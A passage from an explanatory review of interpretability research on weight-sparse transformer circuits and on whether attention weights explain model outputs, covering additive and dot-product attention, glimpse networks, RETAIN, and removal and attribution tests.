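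They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same overall accuracy in predicting code.

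The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. Across the tasks, removing each task's circuit from the model severely damaged performance.

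A circuit for closing nested lists provided a stronger test, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In a very long list, the average should fall too low, and the complete sparse model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use a similar average, but the mistake alone does not prove that they do.

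The researchers chose circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day examining each one closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a broader approach, testing weights one by one. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

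### Bridges to an ordinary model

To explain an existing dense model through sparse circuits, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges" before each attention step and each MLP. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, an encoder $f_i$ translates from dense to sparse and a decoder $g_i$ translates back. Part of the loss is the translation error, scaled to the size of the activations:

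$$L = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

The training also runs hybrids that use the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, connected by a bridge. It penalises any difference between the hybrids' output probabilities and the dense model's. This resembles distillation with soft targets, except that the student has to be interchangeable with its teacher at every layer.

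In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single quote, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

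These interventions show that the dense model's output depends on information that the bridge can locate, but not that the dense model's neurons and attention heads process that information as the sparse circuit does. Testing that would mean changing several successive steps of the circuit and checking whether each change has the same effect on the next step in the dense model.

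## How attention weights are computed and what they show

Distillation and transcoders explain a network by adding a second model, but anyone running a network with attention can record its attention weights directly, because the network calculates them while producing its output. What the weights show depends on how the network calculates them and how it then uses them.

### Scores, weights and a weighted average

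Attention starts with a query, a vector from the part of the network that will use the result. In a translation network, the query is the internal state just before the next word. Each input position has two further vectors, a key and a value. The network compares the query $q$ with each key $k_j$ to get a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average the values $v_j$:

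$$e_j = \text{score}(q, k_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \text{softmax}(e)_j, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The keys therefore affect the weights, and the network averages the values. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) uses this scheme to describe attention over words, image regions, sound and video.

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and values of two numbers each:

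| Position | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 0) | (0.90, 0) |

The output is the sum of the last column, about (1.57, 0.98). Position 1 has by far the largest weight, so a heat map of the weights would shade it most heavily. But it adds the smallest vector to the output, because its value vector is small.

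### Two ways to compute the score

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. This is now known as additive attention:

$$e_{ij} = v_a^\top \tanh(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j)$$

Here the query $s_{i-1}$ is the translation network's state before it produces word $i$. The vector $h_j$ belongs to source position $j$ and is both key and value. The matrices $W_a$ and $U_a$ and the vector $v_a$ are parameters, and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts these parameters together with the rest of the network, using only sentences paired with their translations, with no labels for which source word corresponds to which translated word.

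Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which uses scaled dot-product attention instead. The score is the dot product of query and key (multiply them number by number and add up the results), divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani's team preferred this form because computers can calculate many dot products together as one matrix multiplication, which makes it much faster in practice. It is still widely used, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025).

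The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With vectors of length 64, undivided scores would typically be around 8 in size. Suppose three undivided scores are 16, 8 and 0. The softmax would give the first position 99.97% of the weight, and small changes in the scores would hardly alter that, so the gradients used in training would be very small. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which produce the more even weights in the table.

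### Many sets of weights in a transformer

A transformer computes the query, key and value for a position by multiplying vectors by three different learned matrices. Most of the attention in a transformer is self-attention, where all three come from the same sequence, so each word can draw on the others in that sequence. Where the network must not use later words, it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

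Each layer also runs several attention heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each with its own three matrices and queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that averaging in a single head would blur information from different positions, and that several heads could each average differently.

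Their translation model had six layers for the source sentence, with one attention step each, and six for the translation, with two each, for a total of 18 attention steps and 144 heads. Each head computed a separate set of weights for every position it processed. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit". They showed examples in which heads appeared to perform different tasks, many of them related to the sentence's structure or meaning.

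### Soft and hard attention

The attention described so far is soft, meaning every position the network has not blocked gets a positive weight, however small, and contributes to the average. With hard attention, the network selects a position and uses only the content at that position.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both soft and hard attention into a network that captions photographs. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors. Before each word of the caption, a second network computes a weight for each of the 196 locations. Soft attention averages the vectors using these weights. Hard attention samples one location, using the weights as probabilities.

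With the numbers in the earlier table, soft attention would always output (1.57, 0.98). Hard attention would output (1, 0) about 67% of the time, (0, 4) about 24% and (10, 0) about 9%. Its average over many draws would approach the soft output.

Soft attention is easier to train because its output changes smoothly with the weights. Hard attention makes a discrete choice between locations, so training has to sample locations and reinforce the choices that work well. On a large set of photographs, hard attention scored 25.0 and soft attention 24.3 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions written by people. Soft attention did slightly better on another measure.

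Even in the hard version, a pixel far from every selected location could still affect the caption. Each vector in the grid summarises an area that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' areas, and the average of all 196 vectors sets the caption network's initial state.

### A network that takes glimpses

Ba and colleagues applied hard selection to the pixels themselves. Their network for reading house numbers extends a design from *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014). The network is recurrent, which means it works in steps and carries an internal state from each step to the next.

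For each small crop of the image, called a glimpse, the network computes one vector from the pixels $x_n$ and another from the coordinates $l_n$, and multiplies them number by number:

$$g_n = G_{image}(x_n) \times G_{loc}(l_n)$$

The result updates a lower recurrent layer, which updates an upper one. The upper layer determines the location of the next glimpse, and the lower layer produces the final classification.

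The network needs some information about the whole image to choose its first location, so a separate component processes a small, low-resolution copy and uses it to set the upper layer's initial state. Ba and colleagues deliberately kept this coarse view from the lower layer. Otherwise, classifying from the coarse view might have been easier to learn than combining glimpses.

The training labels give the correct digits but not their locations. During training, the network draws each glimpse location at random from near the predicted coordinates, then classifies the image. For a sampled path $l$ through image $I$ with correct label $y$, the update to the parameters $W$ follows

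$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid l, I)}{\partial W} + \lambda\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \log p(l \mid I)}{\partial W}$$

The first term makes the correct label more probable given the glimpses on this path. The second changes the probability of choosing the path. $R$ is 1 if the classification was correct and 0 otherwise, $b$ is an estimate of how often the network is correct, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. If $b$ is 0.6, a correct answer gives $R - b = 0.4$ and makes the path more likely, while a wrong answer gives −0.6 and makes it less likely. The network therefore learns to choose useful locations more often without anyone marking them.

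To read a house number, the network takes three glimpses per digit and three more to recognise that the number has ended, up to a maximum of 18. The reward depends on how many digits it gets right, and training ignores everything after the first mistake.

In one test, the network had to use four glimpses of each image to identify two handwritten digits on a noisy background. Its error rate was 5%, compared with 7% without the coarse view and 9% for the earlier design by Mnih and colleagues. When it had to add two digits on an empty background, its error rate was 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for a convolutional network.

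On tightly cropped house numbers, a single network reading from left to right had an error rate of 5.1%. Averaging its predictions over several sampled paths reduced this to 4.4%, and adding a second network that reads from right to left reduced it to 3.9%. The combined system used 0.7 billion arithmetic operations per image, a third as many as a convolutional network that Ba and colleagues trained for comparison. On larger images it used about a quarter as many.

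The sequence of locations, or glimpse path, showed that the network had adapted to each task. When adding two digits, it alternated between them, a very different pattern from the one it used to identify pairs. On house numbers, the path followed the slope of the digits up or down.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the glimpse paths found the digits. Ba and colleagues took a network trained on tightly cropped images and ran it on larger ones. They then cropped each larger image to a box around the glimpse path and ran the network again on the crop. The error rate was 5.7%, not far above the 5.1% on images that were already tightly cropped, so the first path must usually have covered the number.

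### What a glimpse path rules out

When a model selects pixels with hard attention, a pixel outside every glimpse and coarse view never reaches the network, so changing it cannot change the answer. Soft attention does not guarantee this. Even with hard attention, a pixel inside a glimpse may have had no influence on the answer.

The guarantee excludes less of the image when the glimpses are larger. For images 100 pixels wide, Mnih and colleagues built each glimpse from four patches with the same centre, 12, 24, 48 and 96 pixels wide, and shrank them all to the same size. One glimpse at the centre covers 92% of the image, although the widest patch keeps only about one number for each 8-by-8 block of pixels. Drawing the network's path as a line of 12-pixel squares would therefore greatly understate what it received. The network's error rate was 10.8%, compared with 16.5% for a convolutional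 network.

In Ba and colleagues' network, the coarse view covers the entire image, so a pixel outside every glimpse can still affect the answer by changing where the glimpses fall. The glimpse vector $g_n$ depends on the coordinates as well as the pixels, and the coordinates depend on the coarse view, so the choice of location could in principle pass information about the rest of the image to the classifier. Averaging over paths weakens the guarantee further, because the answer then depends on every path in the average.

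*Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (Ablavatski, Lu and Cai, 2017) describes a successor to the model that gives up the guarantee almost entirely, because its first glimpse is the whole image. The successor was also trained on the digits' true locations, so a path leading to a digit partly reflects those labels. It misclassified only 0.6% of cluttered digit images.

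The path of glimpses also does not show how the network used the pixels it received. If a classifier takes three glimpses at a 3, it could be relying on the digit's curves, the gaps between them, or an incidental background feature within the patches.

### Word alignments, image regions and medical visits

Early users of soft attention had no comparable guarantee, but the weights often matched what a person would expect. Bahdanau and colleagues examined four translated sentences, three of them chosen at random from sentences of moderate length without unknown words. In one, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The largest weight for "zone" was on "Area", two words ahead, and the largest weight then moved back one word at a time for the rest of the phrase.

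French has several forms of "the", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" fell on both English words, and Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that using both had allowed the network to pick the correct form. This is plausible, but one of the two recurrent networks that compute the source vectors reads the sentence backwards and reaches "man" before "the", so the vector at "the" could have supplied all the necessary information by itself. The weights show that the vector at "man" entered the average, but not that the choice of "l'" depended on it.

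Xu and colleagues mapped where the attention weights fell in a photograph for each word of its caption. To make the maps, they enlarged the 14-by-14 grid of weights sixteenfold in each direction and blurred it. The maps corresponded closely to human intuition, and some suggested why a caption was wrong, as in "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard."

Some of what the maps show comes from how Xu and colleagues built the soft version. The smooth edges of the highlighted regions come from the blurring. During training, they also added the penalty

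$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight of location $i$ for word $t$. For a caption of a given length, this penalty is smallest when every location receives the same total weight over the whole caption. It encourages the weights to move around the image, whether or not each word needs a different region.

The network also multiplies the weighted average by a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes separately for each word. If $\beta_t$ is 0.1, the vector from the image enters the next step at a tenth of its full size. The 196 weights still sum to one, so a map of them looks the same whatever the value of $\beta_t$.

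Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network around interpretable attention from the start. It predicts whether a patient will develop heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at earlier visits. Each visit's vector $v_j$ comes from that visit's codes alone, so it contains no information from other visits. Two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest and compute the weights. One produces a soft attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and the other a list of numbers $\beta_j$, which can be negative, that rescale the parts of the visit's vector:

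$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. A final linear step turns $c$ into a risk score. Because every step after the weights is linear, the score splits exactly into a constant and one contribution for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears at visit $j$ and 0 otherwise, $E_k$ is the code's learned vector, and $W$ contains the weights of the final step. Choi and colleagues point out that $\alpha_j$ alone shows which visit was influential but not why. The contributions also separate the codes within a visit and can count for or against heart failure.

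The network was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. Given one patient who developed heart failure and one who did not, both networks ranked the first as the higher risk about 87% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression on counts of the codes.

Choi and colleagues illustrated the contributions with one patient. Early skin problems added little to the predicted risk, while recent heart conditions accounted for most of it. The predicted risk was 24.7% but fell to 9.0% when they reversed the order of the visits. When they instead added two heart drugs to the record, it fell to 21.7%. They took this as a sign that the drugs can help the patient, although the result concerns only the model's predictions.

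Adding the drugs also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, even though those diagnoses had not changed. The formula for $\omega_{j,k}$ treats the attention weights as fixed, but the network computes them from the codes. Deleting a diagnosis could change the weights on the whole record, so the predicted risk may not change by the amount of that diagnosis's contribution.

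### What a heat map assumes

Brauwers and Frasincar describe each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. By construction, a soft attention weight says less than that. It is the share of one vector in one weighted average, computed by one head at one step. Reading a heat map as a picture of which inputs mattered to the output requires further assumptions, some of which Jain and Wallace tested in 2019:

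- **The vector at a position stands for the input at that position.** This holds for the visits in RETAIN, but not for translation networks that have already mixed the words together.
- **Values of different positions have similar effects.** In the worked example, the position with the largest weight added the smallest vector. Later parts of the network may also respond strongly to some directions in the average and ignore others.
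- **The output depends mainly on the average.** Bahdanau and colleagues' network also uses its previous state and the last word it produced. Each attention step in a transformer adds its original input back to the result, so information can get past the step without any weight recording it.
- **The direction of the effect does not matter, or is obvious.** The weights are never negative, so a map shades evidence for an answer and evidence against it in the same colour.
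- **The weights would stay the same if the input changed.** Removing a word changes the softmax for all the others, and often their scores and values too.
- **One set of weights represents the rest.** A map that averages eight heads treats them as equally important, although the matrix that combines their outputs may amplify one and nearly cancel another.

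## Do attention weights measure importance?

The most heavily shaded word in a heat map is not always the one that mattered most to the output. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With all the weight, the vector at the first position would push the output up by 0.1, and the vector at the second would push it up by 5. Together they give

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59$$

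The second position has a ninth of the first one's weight but contributes more than five times as much.

Importance can also mean how much the output would change without a position, and by that measure the order reverses. If someone removes the first position and the second takes over its weight, the output jumps from 0.59 to 5. Removing the second position lowers it only to 0.1. In general, removing position $i$ and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one moves the average $c$ by

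$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - v_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the position's weight and $v_i$ its value. The fraction is 9 for a weight of 0.9 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1. A heavy weight therefore makes a large change more likely, but the change will still be small if the position's value is close to the average.

Both measures concern positions. A recurrent encoder mixes neighbouring words into the vector at each position, so the effect of even a very important position may come from a different word.

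### Comparing the weights with two other measures

Jain and Wallace tested how well attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained networks on seven two-way classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, separating posts about hockey from posts about baseball, and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They also trained networks on question answering and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither.

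Each network had an encoder, one attention layer and a final layer that made the prediction. The main encoder was recurrent and read the text in both directions. A simpler "average" encoder, included for comparison, processed each word separately, so that words combined only in the attention layer. The two were about equally accurate at classification, but the simpler one was much worse at answering questions.

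For each test document, they compared the weights with two measures:

- **The gradient** is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed.
- **Leave-one-out importance** is how far the output probabilities move when the word is deleted and the network runs again.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If the rankings put $C$ pairs of words in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ words without ties

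$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose the order of three words is "waste", "movie", "time" by attention weight and "waste", "time", "movie" by gradient. Two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, average encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
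|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Question answering (bAbI, three tasks) | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

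Across the seven classification tasks, the average agreement (tau) between attention weights and the gradient, calculated separately for each class or task, ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder and from 0.65 to 0.81 with the simpler one. A tau of 0.08 means that the two rankings order 54% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.47 corresponds to about 74%, and 0.81 to about 91%.

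Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder's mixing of words is the problem. The contrast supports this, but part of it follows from how the gradient works. If $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$ and $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, the average $c$ responds to that word at the rate

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

With the average encoder, word $t$ affects only its own vector, so the sum reduces to a single term, $\alpha_t$ times $\partial h_t/\partial x_t$. The attention weight is then a factor in the measure it is compared with, which guarantees some agreement. With a recurrent encoder, a word can have a large gradient because of the weights on other positions.

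The pattern also holds for long medical records. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) predicted outcomes such as death within a year and complications after knee surgery. Average agreement between attention weights and the gradient ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a recurrent encoder, and from 0.55 to 0.89 with a simple one.

### How much a low correlation proves

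Jain and Wallace accept the objection that neither gradients nor leave-one-out importance shows for certain what a network used. They also accept that how strongly attention weights should correlate with these measures is a matter of judgement. But they argue that consistently weak agreement with more than one such measure should worry anyone who relies on attention weights.

Another objection is that tau counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a long document hardly matter. Suppose two rankings of 100 words agree perfectly on the top five but order the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 485 that include a top word are sure to agree, so tau would be about 0.10, even though a reader who looked only at the darkest words in the heat map would see no disagreement.

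Jain and Wallace reply that unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Yet, except on SNLI, those two measures agree with each other more closely than either does with attention, by over 0.2 on average. Attention weights from the average encoder also agree better with leave-one-out importance, by about 0.375, even though the documents contain just as many unimportant words.

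The reply is good evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle the question. Gradients and leave-one-out importance both measure a word's effect on the output, so they may agree even when the effects are very small. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention weights rank the top few words correctly and the rest arbitrarily. Testing this requires an experiment that starts with the most heavily weighted positions.

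### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran such an experiment on classifiers for question topics and for film, product and business reviews, with five or ten classes each. Some networks applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, while others applied it once to all the words in the document. In both kinds, they set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and recomputed the output. Without rescaling, the average passed to the final layer would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

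This test is easier for attention to pass than a comparison of weights with input words. It leaves the encoder's output unchanged and only checks whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final layer.

Removing the most heavily weighted item usually affected the output more than removing a random one. The exceptions occurred mostly when the two weights were close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In the networks with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of test documents. These networks typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same class, so the network can still predict that class without any one of them.

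They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the most important items first, a few removals should be enough. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient is how fast the probability of the predicted class changes with each attention weight. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradients of the output are 0.1 and 5, so the products are 0.09 and 0.5, which are the two contributions.

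Removal in order of attention weight was often faster than random removal but slower than removal in order of gradient. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient order was faster outnumbered those where the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of attention weight and gradient was often slightly faster still.

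In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed the predicted class more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. The formula for removal helps explain this, since a large weight multiplies the change. In all 24 networks, ranking items by the product of weight and gradient gave a better first item to remove than ranking them by weight alone.

Many decisions changed only after most of the items were removed, even in networks that spread attention over hundreds of words. In those cases, the few words that stand out in a heat map were not enough to explain the decision. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder built each vector only from nearby words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better, but the networks were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate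 than the recurrent ones.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of internal vector. They grouped the vectors with the highest weight in each document, then those with the second highest, and so on, and estimated how much information each group carried about the network's output. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, groups with higher weights consistently tended to carry more information, but the order became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. These results are averages over a whole dataset, so they do not show that the top vector decided any particular case. A vector can also carry information about the output that the final layer does not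 use.

### Tasks that depend on the weights

Attention may also matter more in some tasks than in others. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) point out that the evidence against attention came mostly from classifying single texts. In such a classifier, the score for each position depends only on the vector at that position. They argue that attention then works as a gate that scales each vector up or down, and that its weights don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. In question answering or translation, the score also depends on the question or the translation so far.

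They tested this by giving every position the same weight, either during both training and testing or only during testing. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
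| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions needing one fact (bAbI) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The network hardly needs learned weights for film reviews, but it clearly needs them for the other tasks. On sentence pairs, though, the drop in accuracy follows from the network's design. The second sentence affects only the attention weights, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's vectors. With equal weights, no information about the second sentence reaches the classifier, so accuracy falls to the level of guessing among three equally common labels. The weights are therefore essential to the network, but this doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words were responsible for its answers.

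Vashishth and colleagues also removed single weights, as Serrano and Smith had done. Removing the largest weight affected the output about as much as removing a random one when the model classified single texts, but the difference was substantial in the other tasks. This is more direct evidence that the importance of the weights depends on the task.

In another test, people judged the three most heavily weighted words relevant to the prediction for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews and from 98% to 24% on the questions. The weights on film reviews therefore looked sensible to people even though the network depended little on them. In one review that called a film great but regretted that it was not available on home video, the top words were "great", "too" and "bad", which express conflicting sentiments.

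Jain and Wallace's results suggest that whether attention weights measure importance doesn't depend simply on the task. Question answering needs attention, but with a recurrent encoder the weights agreed less well with gradients and leave-one-out importance there than in most of the classification tasks. Adding attention also helped considerably with clinical notes, even though these are single texts. Given one patient with the outcome in question and one without, the recurrent networks of Jain and colleagues scored the first higher 8 to 13 percentage points more often with attention than without it. The weights' agreement with the gradient was still at most 0.49. A network can therefore depend on attention for its accuracy even when the weights rank the words poorly by importance.

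Transformers differ from these networks because the weights at each position depend on other positions even when the input is a single text. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights in transformers substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task.

### Attributing the output to the input words

It makes sense to use input-attribution methods to find which words affected the output, because they measure this directly. They follow each word's effect through the entire network, including the encoder, the final layer and any path that bypasses attention. They can also calculate a word's effect on a particular class and, unlike attention weights, many can distinguish evidence for that class from evidence against it.

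Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared the two approaches on versions of the transformer BERT trained to classify film reviews and news articles. BERT's classifier bases its prediction on a special token, so their simplest attention ranking used the weights from that token to each word. Their main attribution method was SHAP, which masks different combinations of words in a text. A third method multiplied the attention weights by their gradients and kept only effects that raised the predicted class's score.

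Their removal test masks the top-ranked words and records how far the output for the predicted class falls. If $f(x)$ is that output and $x_{-b}$ is the text without its top $b$ percent of words, the score, called comprehensiveness, is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{b \in \{0, 10, 20, 50\}} \big[f(x) - f(x_{-b})\big]$$

| Ranking | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDb) | News articles (AG News) |
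|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention weights | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights × gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention weights did better than a random ranking on all three datasets but clearly worse than SHAP. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the top-ranked words and masked the rest. In this test, a smaller drop in the output for the predicted class is better, and on the sentences the drop was 0.279 with a random ranking, 0.221 with attention weights and 0.149 with SHAP.

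The comparison somewhat favours SHAP, because SHAP estimates importance by masking words and the test does the same. A review with half its words masked is also unlike the reviews the network normally classifies. Eggen and colleagues add that tests based on the output may miss what attention weights do describe, which is how information moves between tokens. This supports using the weights to study information flow, but not to rank words by their effect on a prediction.

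Multiplying attention weights by gradients largely closed the gap, as it did in Serrano and Smith's experiments. The combined method also needs much less computation than SHAP, because it runs the network once and makes one backward pass to calculate the gradients, while SHAP runs the network many times on masked text. Attention weights can therefore be useful as part of an attribution method, even though they are a weak attribution method by themselves.

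### Training for better removal and insertion scores

Researchers can also train a network so that its heat maps score better on such tests. CAMAL, a method from Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, does this for image classifiers, using training images in which the outline of the object is known. The paper calls its heat maps "attention", but they come from the gradient-based method GradCAM rather than from attention weights. If $m_{in}$ is the average heat inside the object's outline and $m_{out}$ the average outside it, training minimises

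$$L = L_{class} + \lambda\,(m_{out} - m_{in})$$

where $L_{class}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

In the removal test, the researchers blacked out pixels from hottest to coolest on the heat map and recorded the network's confidence. In the insertion test, they started with a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. With a good heat map, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. They summarised each test by the area under the confidence curve. The area was 39% smaller for removal and 35.3% larger for insertion than with networks trained using rough object locations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These figures are averages across six network designs and three datasets (breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers). Accuracy was similar with both kinds of training.

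CAMAL's better scores do not mean that it explains existing networks more faithfully, because its training changes the network as well as the heat map, so the new map describes a different classifier. The training also concentrates the map on the object, and blacking out the object would probably reduce the confidence of most competent classifiers, whatever their own heat maps show. Hundal and colleagues could separate these effects by giving the comparison networks images with pixels removed in the order set by CAMAL's maps. If confidence fell just as quickly, much of the improvement would come from locating the object.

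## Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace's second argument against attention as explanation concerns what the network would have output if it had attended to other words. This argument does not depend on gradients or leave-one-out importance.

One premise is that if the attention weights are why a network gave its output, very different weights should have led to a different output. The other is that very different weights often lead to almost the same output. If both are true, the original weights cannot be why the network gave that output.

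Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that scored 0.01, with "waste" as the most heavily weighted word. They constructed another set of attention weights that highlights "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the new heat map would conclude that "was" had made the review negative. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so explaining the output by highlighting the attended words is misleading.

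### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

To find out how often this happens, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors and the final layer fixed and changed only the weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled each document's weights among its positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change by the total variation distance between the old and new class probabilities:

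$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|$$

With two classes, the change in output is how far the probability of either class moves. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Many other documents also had small median changes, even when one position had a very large weight. A heat map of such a document would single out one word, although moving the emphasis to a random word hardly affects the output.

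The other test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. For question answering, where small changes can add up over many possible answers, the limit was 0.05. The measure of difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\tilde\alpha$ was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i \log\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \tilde\alpha_i}{2}$$

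The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.693, when no position has weight in both. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.368. The search often found alternative weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum. Distant alternatives tended to be harder to find when one word dominated the original weights, but this tendency was weak.

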